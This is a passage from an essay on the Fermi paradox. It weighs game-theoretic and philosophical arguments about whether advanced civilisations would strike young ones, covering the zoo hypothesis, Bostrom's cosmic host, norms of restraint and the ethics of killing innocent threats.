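Smith also asks who would do the killing if every civilisation were too afraid to build anything visible. This is less convincing, because a civilisation might hide its weapons even if it couldn't hide a structure around its star, and one hidden killer would be enough to frighten the others. But he is right that fear of being killed doesn't make it rational for a civilisation to start killing others.

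One of Ou's simulations supports that distinction. It had a hundred civilisations, a tenth of which always attacked whatever they found. Strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and the more successful strategies spread. Broadcasting fell from 70 per cent of civilisations to 5 per cent or less, but striking also nearly died out among the civilisations that weren't set to always attack. Most of the civilisations an attacker found hadn't detected it, so killing them removed few real threats, and strikes often exposed the attacker to others.

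The possibility of unseen witnesses doesn't always make peace the better choice. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen earlier treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume the agent knows everyone involved. He considers an agent that wants to survive as long as possible but can't be sure it has found everyone nearby. In one example, the agent knows that its neighbour will attack it at every opportunity. Striking seems much the better choice here, because over three turns the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 turns if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

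But somebody unseen might destroy the neighbour first, and then protect the agent if it had held back or attack it if it had struck. Dam calculates that striking is sure to be the better choice only if the agent puts the chance that anyone unseen will act at 44.5 per cent or less. Above that limit, the agent could reasonably hold beliefs that make striking the worse choice. Looking ahead two hundred turns instead of two lowers the limit to 3.9 per cent. If nothing is assumed about what unseen parties would do, the limit is below 50 per cent for every course of action, unless the agent knows that all its alternatives would destroy it.

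The same uncertainty weakens arguments for peace, since an unseen party might attack those who cooperate, or even accidentally reward a strike. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it. A much stronger enemy then thinks the agent is slightly less likely to still be there to attack, which is enough to make it attack someone else. The agent is expected to be alive at the start of 4.87 of seven turns if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam says his results recommend no particular course. Witnesses give an agent a reason for restraint only if it has some evidence that they are more likely to punish attackers than anyone else.

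### Attack and defence in space

The chance that a strike succeeds depends partly on distance, as Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on dormant civilisations, discusses in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*. In orbit around the Earth, everything is close together and moving fast, so missiles, lasers and debris are extremely dangerous. Between planets, defenders have the advantage because a missile may take months to reach Mars, and its target can move in the meantime.

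Between stars, the advantage could change as technology improves. Travel is very difficult at first, but a civilisation that masters it may be able to reach any solar system easily. Across a whole galaxy, war may again take too long to organise. At the largest scale, the universe's expansion carries civilisations apart until they can't even send each other signals, so Sandberg thinks the universe as a whole may be very peaceful. He stresses that much of this is unclear.

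Very fast vessels would help an attacker. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel that travels so close to the speed of light that, over a year's journey, its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. Unlike a planet, the vessel could protect itself by changing course unpredictably. A weapon moving at that speed would give a planet's inhabitants almost no warning.

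Travelling this fast could also make a civilisation more afraid of others. A year in the outside world would last less than an hour on board, so a thousand years of someone else's technological progress would pass in less than six weeks for the travellers. The paper argues that because rivals could emerge so quickly, the travellers would have a strong motive to hide or to send out probes to destroy possible enemies early.

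Distance creates other problems for an attacker. Kuusela and Roy cite a 2013 paper by Korhonen, who argues that uncertainty would deter a first strike. By the time the attack arrived, the target might have become stronger than the attacker. Some of its people might survive and want revenge, and other civilisations might notice the attack and decide they didn't want such a dangerous neighbour. Kuusela and Roy's simulation leaves these problems out because its attacks are instant and complete.

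A civilisation can make itself much harder to destroy by spreading out. Suppose each strike has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying a settlement. An attacker that strikes every settlement once has a 90 per cent chance of wiping out a civilisation with one settlement, 35 per cent with ten, and 12 per cent with twenty. Old civilisations with many settlements might therefore have little to gain by striking each other first, while a young civilisation on a single planet could not survive a strike or threaten to return one.

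Another of Ou's simulations shows how dangerous this could be for young civilisations. Civilisations grew over time and used Ou's formulas to decide whether to strike. Those that weren't inherently hostile struck 68 per cent of the civilisations they found that were at most a fifth of their size, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Typically, 13 per cent of newcomers survived their first hundred steps. When Ou prevented growth and made all civilisations equally strong, no civilisation struck first and 87 per cent of newcomers survived.

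Removing the inherently hostile civilisations made almost no difference, because a strong civilisation risked almost nothing by striking a small one. Its strike was nearly certain to succeed, and any reply would be weak. Attacks became less common when witnesses were more likely to see them. These results depend on the settings Ou chose and are not evidence about real aliens, but they suggest that a balance of power protects only civilisations strong enough to be part of it.

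### Attacking those one values

An agent can value another civilisation and still attack it. Kuusela and Roy's universalists dislike destroying others, but they lose only 0.1 by doing so, compared with 1 if they are destroyed themselves. These losses are V and L in the condition for sparing a neighbour, V + I ≥ C + pL, where p is the chance of being destroyed. With I and C set at zero, a universalist spares its neighbour only while p is at most 10 per cent. An agent that valued its neighbour's survival as much as its own would never attack out of fear for itself, though it might still attack to protect a third party.

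In Ou's simulation of growing civilisations, the penalty for launching a strike was only 0.05 per cent of the loss from being destroyed. When Ou raised it to 5 per cent, attacks almost stopped. If we treat this penalty as moral reluctance, an agent that valued a young neighbour's survival at a twentieth of its own would usually have spared it. This is a modest amount of concern by human standards, but fifty million times the one billionth that might persuade a secure AI to provide for humanity.

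An agent's good values reassure its neighbour only if the neighbour knows about them. Two universalists have no reason to fight if each is sure of the other's values, but they may fight if each suspects that the other is selfish. A kind agent that hides to protect itself also makes it harder for its neighbours to learn that it is kind.

Even an agent with a peaceful record may be hard to predict. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* objects that we can't say what would be rational for aliens without knowing how much risk they will accept. It also objects to treating a divided civilisation as one rational agent. A neighbour might have to worry about whoever controls the weapons, even if most of the population wants peace.

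The models also leave out many alternatives to attack. Once civilisations in Ou's model have found each other, they can only wait or strike, while those in Kuusela and Roy's can also hide. A strong agent that valued a young neighbour could protect itself by settling more worlds, so that no single strike would destroy it, or by stationing a guard near the neighbour to watch for dangerous weapons. A guard would be much riskier against an equal rival, which might mistake it for the start of an invasion and attack.

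## Whether advanced civilisations would share norms of restraint

A civilisation that could safely destroy a young neighbour might still hold back if civilisations like it shared a norm against doing so. A *norm* is a rule that several parties follow partly because each expects the others to follow it. Nobody has observed a norm between civilisations, so the case for one depends on arguments about which civilisations last and how they would reason.

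### The zoo hypothesis

The astronomer John Ball suggested in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it doesn't interact with us because it has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find these aliens, since they don't want to be found and have the technology to make sure of it. Our failure to find any is what we would expect if Ball were right, but also if the galaxy were empty.

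The keepers of the zoo could have various motives. In *Xenology*, the scientist and novelist David Brin mentions a quarantine until humanity is socially mature, and a simple rule against interference. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, describes Fogg's version, in which advanced species value information above everything else. They would watch the Earth in secret because contact would spoil what they were studying.

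The astronomer Frank Drake objected that human history does not support an ethic of non-interference, and that nothing suggests we would adopt one if we were colonising other stars. Humans protect some isolated peoples and wild places, but we usually began only after taking over most of the others.

A more serious problem is that every civilisation has to obey the rule. Explaining Science's *the zoo hypothesis* (2017) points out that civilisations that arose independently would probably have very different values, and that the zoo would end if even one tried to contact us. If there were 100 civilisations and each had a 99 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obeyed would be about 37 per cent. With 1,000 civilisations, it would be about 0.004 per cent. Lane cites an estimate that at least 2.8 million technological civilisations could have arisen in our galaxy. For an even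 chance that all of them obeyed, each one's chance of breaking the rule could be at most about one in four million.

These sums treat each civilisation's choice as independent. A zoo would be much more stable if advanced civilisations all developed similar values, or if one of them made the others obey.

### Silence to keep civilisations different

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart gives a reason for advanced civilisations to stay silent. He thinks that intelligence takes ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms as it advances, until it reaches something like a black hole, where civilisations might eventually merge. In an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, Smart adds that they could then compare what they had learned, since each would have its own incomplete science and experience. They would have more to teach one another if they had developed separately.

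The distances between stars make conversation impractical, so a civilisation could make contact only by sending a one-way message or a probe. Smart argues that the civilisations that received it would develop along more similar lines, which would reduce the diversity of civilisations. Advanced civilisations that valued this diversity might therefore come to see contact as wrong.

However, a civilisation that stays silent may lose a neighbour it could have saved. Suppose two civilisations are 10 apart on Weitzman's measure of diversity, and a message would reduce this to 5 but raise the younger one's chance of survival to 80 per cent. If its chance without the message is 30 per cent, the expected diversity of the pair is 3 with silence and 4 with the message, so an agent that wanted diversity should send it. If its chance without the message is 50 per cent, silence gives 5 and the message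 still gives 4, so the agent should stay silent. Smart's argument therefore works best for young civilisations that are likely to survive without help.

Most of Smart's hypothesis is speculative, but he makes some predictions that astronomers could test. Radio leakage from young civilisations should reliably stop as they mature, and planets with signs of life should be much rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the older civilisations would be. He also believes that networks of minds become more ethical the longer they survive, but admits there is little science to prove or disprove this.

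### Whether aggressive societies destroy themselves

Old civilisations might also be peaceful because the violent ones died out early. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), excerpted in the online collection *fermi paradox*, the astronomer Carl Sagan writes that science gives civilisations immense power to save and take lives. He says that some limit what may be done and survive, while others perish. Sagan and William Newman had argued in 1983 that aggressive societies tend to destroy themselves before they can spread to other stars. They also suggested that truly advanced cultures would stop their populations from growing, a suggestion Brin calls making excuses for extraterrestrials.

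But a civilisation needs internal peace to survive its own weapons, and it can have that peace without being kind to outsiders. The figures below are invented.

| Type of civilisation | Number at first | Chance of survival | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent at home and towards strangers | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Peaceful at home, hostile to strangers | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Peaceful at home and towards strangers | 30 | 90% | 27 |

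Self-destruction removes nearly all the civilisations that are violent at home, but it reduces the share that are hostile to strangers only from 70 per cent to 53 per cent. Lane likewise sees no reason to think a society's ethics would extend to other planets. Its members might be altruistic towards one another and hostile to everyone else.

A civilisation's nations begin as strangers to each other, so a civilisation that makes peace among them may have learned to tolerate outsiders. This is partly true of humans, but our nuclear powers have avoided war with one another partly because each could retaliate. A young civilisation could not retaliate against an old one, so the old one would lack this reason for restraint.

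Self-destruction may also be too rare to matter much. Lane thinks nuclear war, engineered diseases and environmental disasters would seldom kill everyone, especially once a civilisation had settled more than one planet. Out-of-control AI might kill everyone, but it would then take its makers' place, and Sagan's argument gives no reason to expect it to be peaceful.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) gives a different argument for expecting old civilisations to be peaceful. He thinks morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation. For example, if a hunter shares a large catch with an unlucky one, the other may return the favour later, and both survive. A hunter who never shares may starve when his own luck runs out. Sharing is easy for the lucky hunter because the last part of a large catch does him little good.

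Vallstrom expects the same to be true of civilisations and superintelligent AIs. He defines diminishing returns as benefits that eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources used, as a logarithm does. For example, a civilisation that gained one point of benefit each time its territory grew tenfold would have 5 points with 100,000 star systems and 11 with 100 billion, roughly a whole galaxy. A millionth of the galaxy would give it almost half the benefit of owning all of it. Vallstrom concludes that old civilisations may have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies, and that cooperation becomes more worthwhile as they grow richer.

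His evidence comes from humans, who on the whole have become richer, less violent and less prejudiced over the last few centuries. In one experiment, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But he also cites experiments in which people offered others a smaller share as the sum grew, and others in which they were more willing to lie for larger rewards. According to an article in Nautilus, although cooperation often succeeds on Earth, it isn't clear that this applies to life elsewhere.

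Even if wellbeing has diminishing returns, security may not. A civilisation with more territory than it could enjoy might still take another thousand systems to keep them from a rival. Vallstrom's view also undermines Sagan's. Vallstrom expects evolution to favour societies that cooperate well enough to avoid nuclear war, and if most societies avoid it, very few aggressive ones will have destroyed themselves.

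### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers whether there might be norms for the whole of existence. The *cosmic host* is his term for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running our world if it is a computer simulation.

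Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because it could arise in several ways. The universe may be infinite or immensely large, in which case it probably contains many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply that there are many universes. If we live in a simulation, it must have at least one simulator. Humans might also build a superintelligence that becomes a host. Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that there are aliens in the part of the universe we can observe, so much of the host may be unable to reach us.

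The host might still care about what happens here, and even a member that could reach us might choose not to control us. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. Even if a legal serum could guarantee that the child would choose to take it over, the parents might refuse to use it out of respect for the child's autonomy. A strong civilisation with that attitude would have a moral reason to leave a weaker one alone, even if it cared a great deal about what the weaker one did.

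### How cosmic norms could form

A host with many members has norms only if its members agree on something. Bostrom allows that they might be in conflict, but he describes several ways they could come to agree.

Advanced civilisations might develop similar values. Some philosophers have held that sufficiently enlightened individuals would all want the same things. Societies that can consult AI advisers and redesign themselves might also converge on the same way of life. Bostrom says that human societies' failure to agree so far is only weak evidence against this, because technology will profoundly change the conditions they live in.

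Shared values wouldn't necessarily be kind, though, or bring peace. Bostrom gives the example of superintelligences that each think "I want high reward". They have the same goal in one sense, but each wants the reward for itself, so another such superintelligence would be no help and might be a competitor.

Civilisations that meet could develop norms through repeated dealings, as humans do. Even enemies may want rules, and two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. But the distances between stars leave few chances to build trust or punish cheating. Neighbours would also find it much harder to check how one of them treated a young civilisation deep inside its own territory than to check what happened at their shared border.

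Members that never meet might coordinate by predicting one another's choices. This is the most speculative possibility, and it depends on how similar the members are.

### Cooperating with agents one cannot contact

*Evidential cooperation* means cooperating with agents one cannot contact, because similar reasoners are likely to choose alike. For example, you and an exact copy of you might be in separate rooms, each deciding whether to give up £3 so that the other receives £10. Your choice doesn't affect your copy's, but because you think in the same way, your copy will almost certainly choose as you do. You can therefore expect to end up £7 richer if you give, and no richer if you refuse.

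An advanced civilisation might reason in the same way about distant strangers. Suppose that it loses 3 units by sparing a weaker neighbour, and gains 10 if another civilisation does the same, because it cares about the rest of the universe. The percentages below are invented.

| The other civilisation | Shows restraint if this one does | Shows restraint if this one doesn't | Expected gain from restraint |
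|---|---|---|---|
| A near copy | 95% | 5% | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Quite similar | 70% | 30% | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Slightly similar | 60% | 40% | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 0 − 3 = −3 |

Cooperation is worthwhile only if one civilisation's restraint makes the other's restraint at least 30 percentage points more likely. The increase might be much smaller between civilisations with different bodies, histories and ways of reasoning.

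In a very large universe, the number of civilisations could make up for weak similarity between them. If one civilisation's restraint made restraint by each of 1,000 others 0.1 percentage points more likely, it could expect one more of them to show restraint. If that were worth 10 units, it would justify giving up 3. But if the others' choices were unrelated to its own, the benefit would be zero however many there were.

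The argument has two further weaknesses. A civilisation that cared only about its own surroundings would gain nothing from restraint in another galaxy. Many decision theorists also think that an agent should count only what its choice causes. On their view, the civilisation gives up 3 units and gains nothing, since its restraint has no effect on anyone far away.

### Reasons to follow the norms

Bostrom thinks that if cosmic norms exist, we could have both prudential and moral reasons to follow them. The prudential reason is that how well we follow them may affect how others treat us. The moral reason could be that morality partly consists of such norms, or that the host knows more about morality than we do. We might also owe the host some deference, much as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough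 to shut it.

The passengers in this example make requests of someone who could overpower them, but a cosmic host would be far stronger than us. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it while giving up almost nothing is domination rather than a norm. We would still have a prudential reason to obey such a rule, but its existence alone would give us little moral reason to.

Bostrom's case therefore needs several things to be true at once.

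| Step | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A host exists and cares about distant places | Advanced agents with lasting preferences about the universe at large | They care only about their own territory |
| Its members agree | They can communicate, or predict one another | Their minds are too different |
| Their agreement is a norm | Several members accept it and expect others to | One member imposes its will |
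| We have reason to follow it | Consequences for us, or moral authority | It can't affect us, and it is unjust |
| We can find out what it is | Messages from the host, or reliable reasoning | No message arrives and we guess wrongly |

If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. Bostrom's partial answer to the last problem is that a superintelligence would be much better than we are at working out the norms. But it might be unable to discover by thought alone whether anyone else exists.

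### The splinter group

Even if every advanced civilisation officially practised restraint, some of their members might not. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that once launching a colonising mission becomes easy enough, a small group could do it against everyone else's wishes. Only that group's descendants would then spread.

Even very reliable control is likely to fail over long periods. If a society has a one in 10,000 chance each century of failing to stop such a launch, the chance of at least one launch is about 63 per cent over a million years and more than 99.99 per cent over ten million. The same reasoning counts against the zoo hypothesis, since a splinter group that wanted to meet us could break the silence.

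Others might stop the splinter group after it left, but they would have to act quickly. If its probes travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and nobody noticed for 1,000 years, pursuers moving twice as fast would need another 1,000 years to catch them. By then the probes would be 200 light years from home and could have built many copies of themselves along the way. A police force would do much better if it already had machines waiting at the places a splinter group might go.

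An early civilisation could have stationed the guards. Vallstrom calculates that at a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation near the centre of the Milky Way could reach all of it in about 500,000 years. If a new civilisation appeared only once every 50 million years, the first would have plenty of time to station guards everywhere before the second appeared. But if 2.8 million civilisations appeared at regular intervals over five billion years, a new one would appear about every 1,800 years, or about 280 while the first was still spreading. Expansion is therefore easiest to police when civilisations are rare.

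A civilisation with guards at every star would itself have expanded across the galaxy, though it might use very little of the resources there. Other civilisations would have to trust it not to take more. If they could not resist it, its rule against expansion would be domination, and young civilisations would be safe only as long as it wanted them to be. Splinter groups could also form among the guards.

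### Whether the weak would be protected

Norms among the powerful can protect those who have no say in them, as laws against cruelty protect dogs. But powerful civilisations might equally agree not to attack one another and leave each free to treat weaker civilisations in its territory as it liked.

Bostrom lists several ways influence over cosmic norms might be divided. Each person, each civilisation or each unit of energy might have one vote, or older or more powerful civilisations might have more votes. He argues that we should not insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses a different one. Humanity would have 0.1 per cent of the influence if each of 1,000 civilisations had one vote, and almost none if votes depended on energy.

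A host that gave the weak little influence could still care about their welfare. Bostrom suggests that it might favour newcomers that cooperate and are satisfied with modest resources, which would suit humans, since most of us would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of 100. But following cosmic norms would not guarantee anyone's survival. In the extreme case he describes, a superintelligence that fully shared the host's aims would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. Such a superintelligence might not protect us if the host also preferred that humans not exist.

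A strong civilisation has a better reason to protect the weak if it can't be sure that it is the strongest. It might reason that stronger civilisations decide how to treat it in much the same way as it decides how to treat weaker ones. Its own mercy would then be evidence that it would receive mercy. This is evidential cooperation again, but here the civilisation also gains protection, so it has a reason to be merciful even if it doesn't care about distant places.

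That reason disappears if the civilisation discovers that nobody stronger exists. Bostrom similarly argues that some of humanity's prudential reasons to follow moral norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed later humanity would not have. If civilisations followed a norm only because of such uncertainty, it would give the weak the least protection from the best-informed civilisations.

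Restraint also differs from rescue. Vallstrom thinks an old civilisation would probably help another old one if the other asked for help and needed little, but would not intervene everywhere. He doubts we would blame such civilisations for failing to save the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals. Smart's silent civilisations might watch a young one destroy itself. A norm of restraint alone would protect humanity from conquest, but not from an asteroid or our own weapons.

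### Whether the norms would hold in an emergency

A norm matters most when a civilisation has a strong reason to break it. The rough sum for sparing a neighbour can include the penalty for doing so:

V + I + qF ≥ C + pL

Here q is the chance that others discover the killing and punish it, and F is what the killer would then lose. In the first example of a dangerous neighbour, where L was 1,000, the agent spared its neighbour as long as p was at most 4.5 per cent. If q is 50 per cent and F is 200, that limit rises to 14.5 per cent. But if the agent fears for its whole future, so that L is 100,000, the same risk of punishment raises the limit only from 0.045 per cent to 0.145 per cent.

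To restrain an agent that fears for its existence, the punishment would have to threaten its existence too. If punishment would be as bad for the agent as an attack by its neighbour, the agent obeys roughly as long as it thinks punishment is the more likely of the two. The other civilisations would have to be willing to fight a powerful member of their own group over a weak outsider, perhaps centuries after the outsider had died.

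Frightened agents may also exaggerate the danger. Lane quotes the US vice-president Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty in deciding how to respond. With the original figures and the 50 per cent chance of punishment, an agent that saw a 1 per cent danger would clearly spare its neighbour, but it would attack if it treated that danger as a certainty.

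Lane thinks that an advanced civilisation would secretly gather information from a young one until the danger outweighed the value of what it was learning, and would then act to remove the threat, though not necessarily by killing everyone. This theory doesn't depend on norms. Like Noah Smith, he takes our survival as evidence that no ancient civilisation nearby kills others at the first sign of life. But our survival fits secret observation as well as it fits a norm of restraint, because humans are not yet dangerous enough for the two explanations to predict different outcomes.

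A norm would be more reliable if civilisations valued it for its own sake. It would then add to V, and they would follow it even when nobody was watching. They could also set rules for emergencies in advance, as humans have done with the Geneva Conventions, which limit what armies may do in war. Bostrom suggests that a good member of the cosmic community might promote similar rules during conflicts among the host, though he warns that clumsy interference could do harm.

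Emergencies that threaten everyone are harder to prepare for. If a young civilisation were about to release something that would spread and destroy its neighbours, advanced civilisations might not punish whoever destroyed that civilisation first. They might have agreed beforehand that restraint didn't apply in such a case, and each might be relieved that someone else had acted.

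## Sacrificing one civilisation to protect others

An agent that does not fear for itself might still destroy a young civilisation to save neighbouring civilisations. The watchers who see the Earth's atmosphere changing would sacrifice one civilisation to save several.

### Selfish and universalist civilisations

In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman distinguish selfish civilisations from universalist ones. A selfish civilisation gives final value only to what is its own, such as its members' lives. A universalist civilisation gives the same thing the same value wherever it occurs, so if it values lives, an alien's life counts as much as a citizen's. By this standard, much of human ethics is selfish, because it gives final value only to human things.

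People usually associate universalism with peace. Baum and colleagues think this is because humans are so alike. Wars make nearly everyone involved less happy, so anyone who wants to maximise happiness will usually try to prevent them. Aliens might be too different from us for this to hold. If they valued lives and could support more of them with our resources than we do, they would have a reason to destroy us. Similarly, some humans who value ecosystems for their own sake already argue that the Earth would be better with far fewer people or none.

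Universalists might even destroy themselves. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, imagines that humans want as much happiness as possible and meet aliens who are better at being happy. The aliens want ecosystems to flourish, and find that humans are better at looking after them. Each civilisation would then have a reason to kill itself to make room for the other, and they might race to do it first. Baum admits this may sound absurd, but regards it as another case of sacrifice for the greater good.

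### The case for striking first

The watchers are universalists who value civilisations as such. Their argument for destroying humanity needs six premises:

1. Civilisations have final value, and each counts equally.
2. An agent may add these values together, so saving several civilisations can justify destroying one.
3. A young civilisation that expands fast is likely enough to destroy others later.
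4. No milder measure would give a better result.
5. The civilisation will be much harder to stop if the agent waits for better evidence.
6. An agent may kill people for what their society might do.

Baum and colleagues present the third and fifth premises as things the watchers might believe. They don't consider whether the watchers might confine humanity instead, which is what the fourth premise is about.

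Suppose, for illustration, that an expanding civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of destroying six others, and that all seven are equally valuable. If the agent waits, three civilisations are lost on average. If it destroys the expanding one, one is lost. The agent could also contain the expanding civilisation, for instance by turning back any ship that leaves its home system. Suppose containment removes 30 per cent of that civilisation's value, because its people lose some of their freedom. Containment may also fail.

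| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50% × 6 | 3 |
| Destroy | 1 | 1 |
| Contain, if this works 90% of the time | 0.3 + 10% × 3 | 0.6 |
| Contain, if this works 70% of the time | 0.3 + 30% × 3 | 1.2 |

Containment is better than destruction if it works more than about 77 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it is better even if the civilisation is certain to attack when free, since the expected loss is then 0.9. At 70 per cent, destruction is better if the chance of an attack is above about 39 per cent.

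In the table, the agent decides only once, but an agent that tries containment may be able to change its mind. Suppose containment works 70 per cent of the time, and the agent notices half of the failures early enough to destroy the civilisation after all. The expected loss falls from 1.2 to 0.855, so trying containment is better than destroying the civilisation at once. The fifth premise is meant to rule this out, but it does so only if an escaped civilisation quickly becomes too strong to stop.

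The 0.3 figure matters as much as the reliability. Baum points out that a civilisation could collect the light of a billion stars instead of one. If its value grew in proportion to its energy, confining it to its own star would remove all but a billionth of its potential value. The agent would then see containment as almost as bad as destruction, and less certain to work. An agent that saw diminishing returns to energy would see a much smaller loss. One that simply counted civilisations would see hardly any, because the confined civilisation would still exist.

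### Adding up civilisations

Baum defends the second premise, that values can be added across civilisations. He thinks our species and where we live are arbitrary coincidences, so neither should affect how much a being's happiness counts. He also rejects absolute prohibitions, arguing that if torturing one person would spare many others from torture, refusing would only let more people suffer.

The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians treat many people as though they were one. A person may accept pain at the dentist because they will benefit later, but when an agent destroys one civilisation to save six, those who lose everything get nothing in return. Numbers can still matter. If a disaster threatened seven civilisations and an agent could save either one or six, most people would want it to save the six. But killing one to save the others needs a justification beyond the number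 saved.

Even an agent that accepts the addition may not reach the watchers' conclusion. Suppose the agent values happiness, and the expanding civilisation would fill the six worlds with people twice as happy as those it killed. A 50 per cent chance of losing 6 and gaining 12 is worth 3 on average, so the agent should let the conquest happen. Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, compares such cases to the *utility monster*, an imaginary creature that gets so much value from whatever it consumes that some universalists would have to feed themselves to it. He notes that the monster is no longer merely hypothetical if superior aliens exist.

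An agent that values diversity might also spare the aggressor. Suppose that the six threatened civilisations are much alike, each at a distance of 1 from the others, while the expanding one is at a distance of 10 from all of them. On Weitzman's measure, the seven together have a diversity of 15. Destroying the expanding civilisation would leave 5, a loss of 10. If the expanding civilisation destroyed the other six, only one would remain and diversity would fall to zero, a loss of 15. But if the chance of that is 50 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is only 7.5. The agent would therefore risk the six similar civilisations rather than destroy the unusual one.

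The watchers' argument therefore works for an agent that counts civilisations, but not for every agent that cares about them.

### Judging the future from the present

Greenhouse gases are good evidence that a planet has industry, but an observer could infer little from them about how its inhabitants would treat aliens. The evidence would also be out of date. In 2026, an observer 50 light years away would see the Earth of 1976. If it launched a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light, the weapon would arrive in 2526 and kill people because of gases their ancestors had emitted 550 years earlier.

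Fast growth might also be less dangerous than it looks. Haqq-Misra and Baum have suggested, in their Sustainability Solution, that we see no aliens because exponential growth can't last on the scale of a galaxy. If they are right, a civilisation that grows too fast may collapse before it reaches anyone. But Baum and colleagues note that it could use up a neighbour's resources before collapsing, and that another civilisation might expand at the fastest rate it could sustain and never collapse. The watchers would have to tell these kinds of civilisation apart.

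The watchers would also have to know how common dangerous civilisations are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 young civilisations would each go on to destroy six others. Suppose also that 90 of those 100 expand fast while young, as do 360 of the 900 harmless ones. A civilisation that expands fast has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, because 90 of the 450 are. Destroying all 450 would save 540 others, so it would be worthwhile by the watchers' count, although four-fifths of those destroyed would never have hurt anyone.

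If only 50 of the 1,000 were dangerous and the other rates stayed the same, 45 dangerous civilisations and 380 harmless ones would expand fast. The watchers would destroy 425 to save 270. To know whether their policy does more good than harm, they must know whether one young civilisation in ten is dangerous or one in twenty. They could learn this only by watching many young civilisations grow up and leaving some of them alone long enough to do harm.

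A civilisation that knew about the watchers could also change what they saw. Baum and colleagues recommend that humans avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, in particular by limiting greenhouse gases, though they say there may be much stronger reasons to limit them. They also advise against denying our environmental record in any message we send, since aliens who had studied our atmosphere would know we were lying. An aggressive civilisation could limit its emissions too, so clean air would then be weak evidence of good intentions. Baum's earlier paper likewise warns that extraterrestrials might misinform us about their ethics.

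A dangerous civilisation may also reform. The philosopher Savulescu argues that humans threaten other sentient life in the universe, and that we have a duty not to become the aggressive aliens Stephen Hawking feared. He proposes moral enhancement, which means making people morally better, perhaps by biological means. Whether or not this would work, a society whose members worry about harming strangers is less predictable than the agents watching it assume, and a warning might be enough to change its behaviour.

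### Killing the innocent

Most people in a dangerous civilisation would have done nothing to deserve death. Children would have had no part in its plans, some adults would have opposed the plans, and the eventual attackers might not be born for centuries. In *Militant Intolerant People*, Medina suggests that the innocent are those who intend no harm to anyone, through action or inaction, and he thinks it wrong to target them.

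Philosophers disagree about whether you may kill an innocent person who is about to kill you. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines that someone throws a man down a well while you are at the bottom. If he lands on you, he will survive the fall but you will die. You could disintegrate him first with a ray gun. He is an *innocent threat* because he endangers your life through no choice of his own.

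Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that you may kill the falling man because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even though he isn't to blame. Michael Otsuka replied in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994) that the man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is. If you may not kill a bystander to save your life, he argued, you may not kill the falling man either.

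If Otsuka is right, it is wrong for the watchers to defend others by killing the innocent members of a dangerous society. Thomson's view helps the watchers less than it might seem to. Her falling man will certainly kill you with his own body unless you stop him, whereas a child on an expanding planet will probably never harm an alien. The watchers would be killing the child because of what other people might do later, so she is closer to a bystander than to the falling man.

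Baum and colleagues describe a case that fits the example better, in which a benevolent civilisation accidentally releases an AI it can't control, or probes that copy themselves and spread across the galaxy. With the machines already on their way, other civilisations could destroy them without wronging their makers. Destroying the makers' planet as well would be much harder to justify, unless it kept producing the machines and nothing else could stop it.

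Someone who agrees with Otsuka might still accept killing innocent people to prevent a vastly greater disaster. Avoiding an expected loss of three civilisations is not obviously enough to justify the certain loss of one. It might be if the danger were close to certain and the machines threatened a thousand civilisations, but few forecasts about a young society could support such a claim.

### Tolerating the intolerant

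Political philosophers have faced a smaller version of the watchers' problem in asking what a tolerant society should do about members who would end toleration if they could. Karl Popper called this the paradox of tolerance in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that a society that tolerates even those bent on destroying it may lose both its tolerance and its tolerant members. He therefore claimed a right to suppress the intolerant, by force if necessary.

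Popper set conditions on using force against the intolerant, though people often cite him to justify silencing extremists. He wrote that suppressing intolerant ideas would be most unwise as long as argument could answer them and public opinion could keep them in check. Force might become necessary when the intolerant refused to argue and taught their followers to reply with fists or pistols. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* points out that Popper discussed the paradox of tolerance in a footnote, barely returned to it, and was not calling for censorship.

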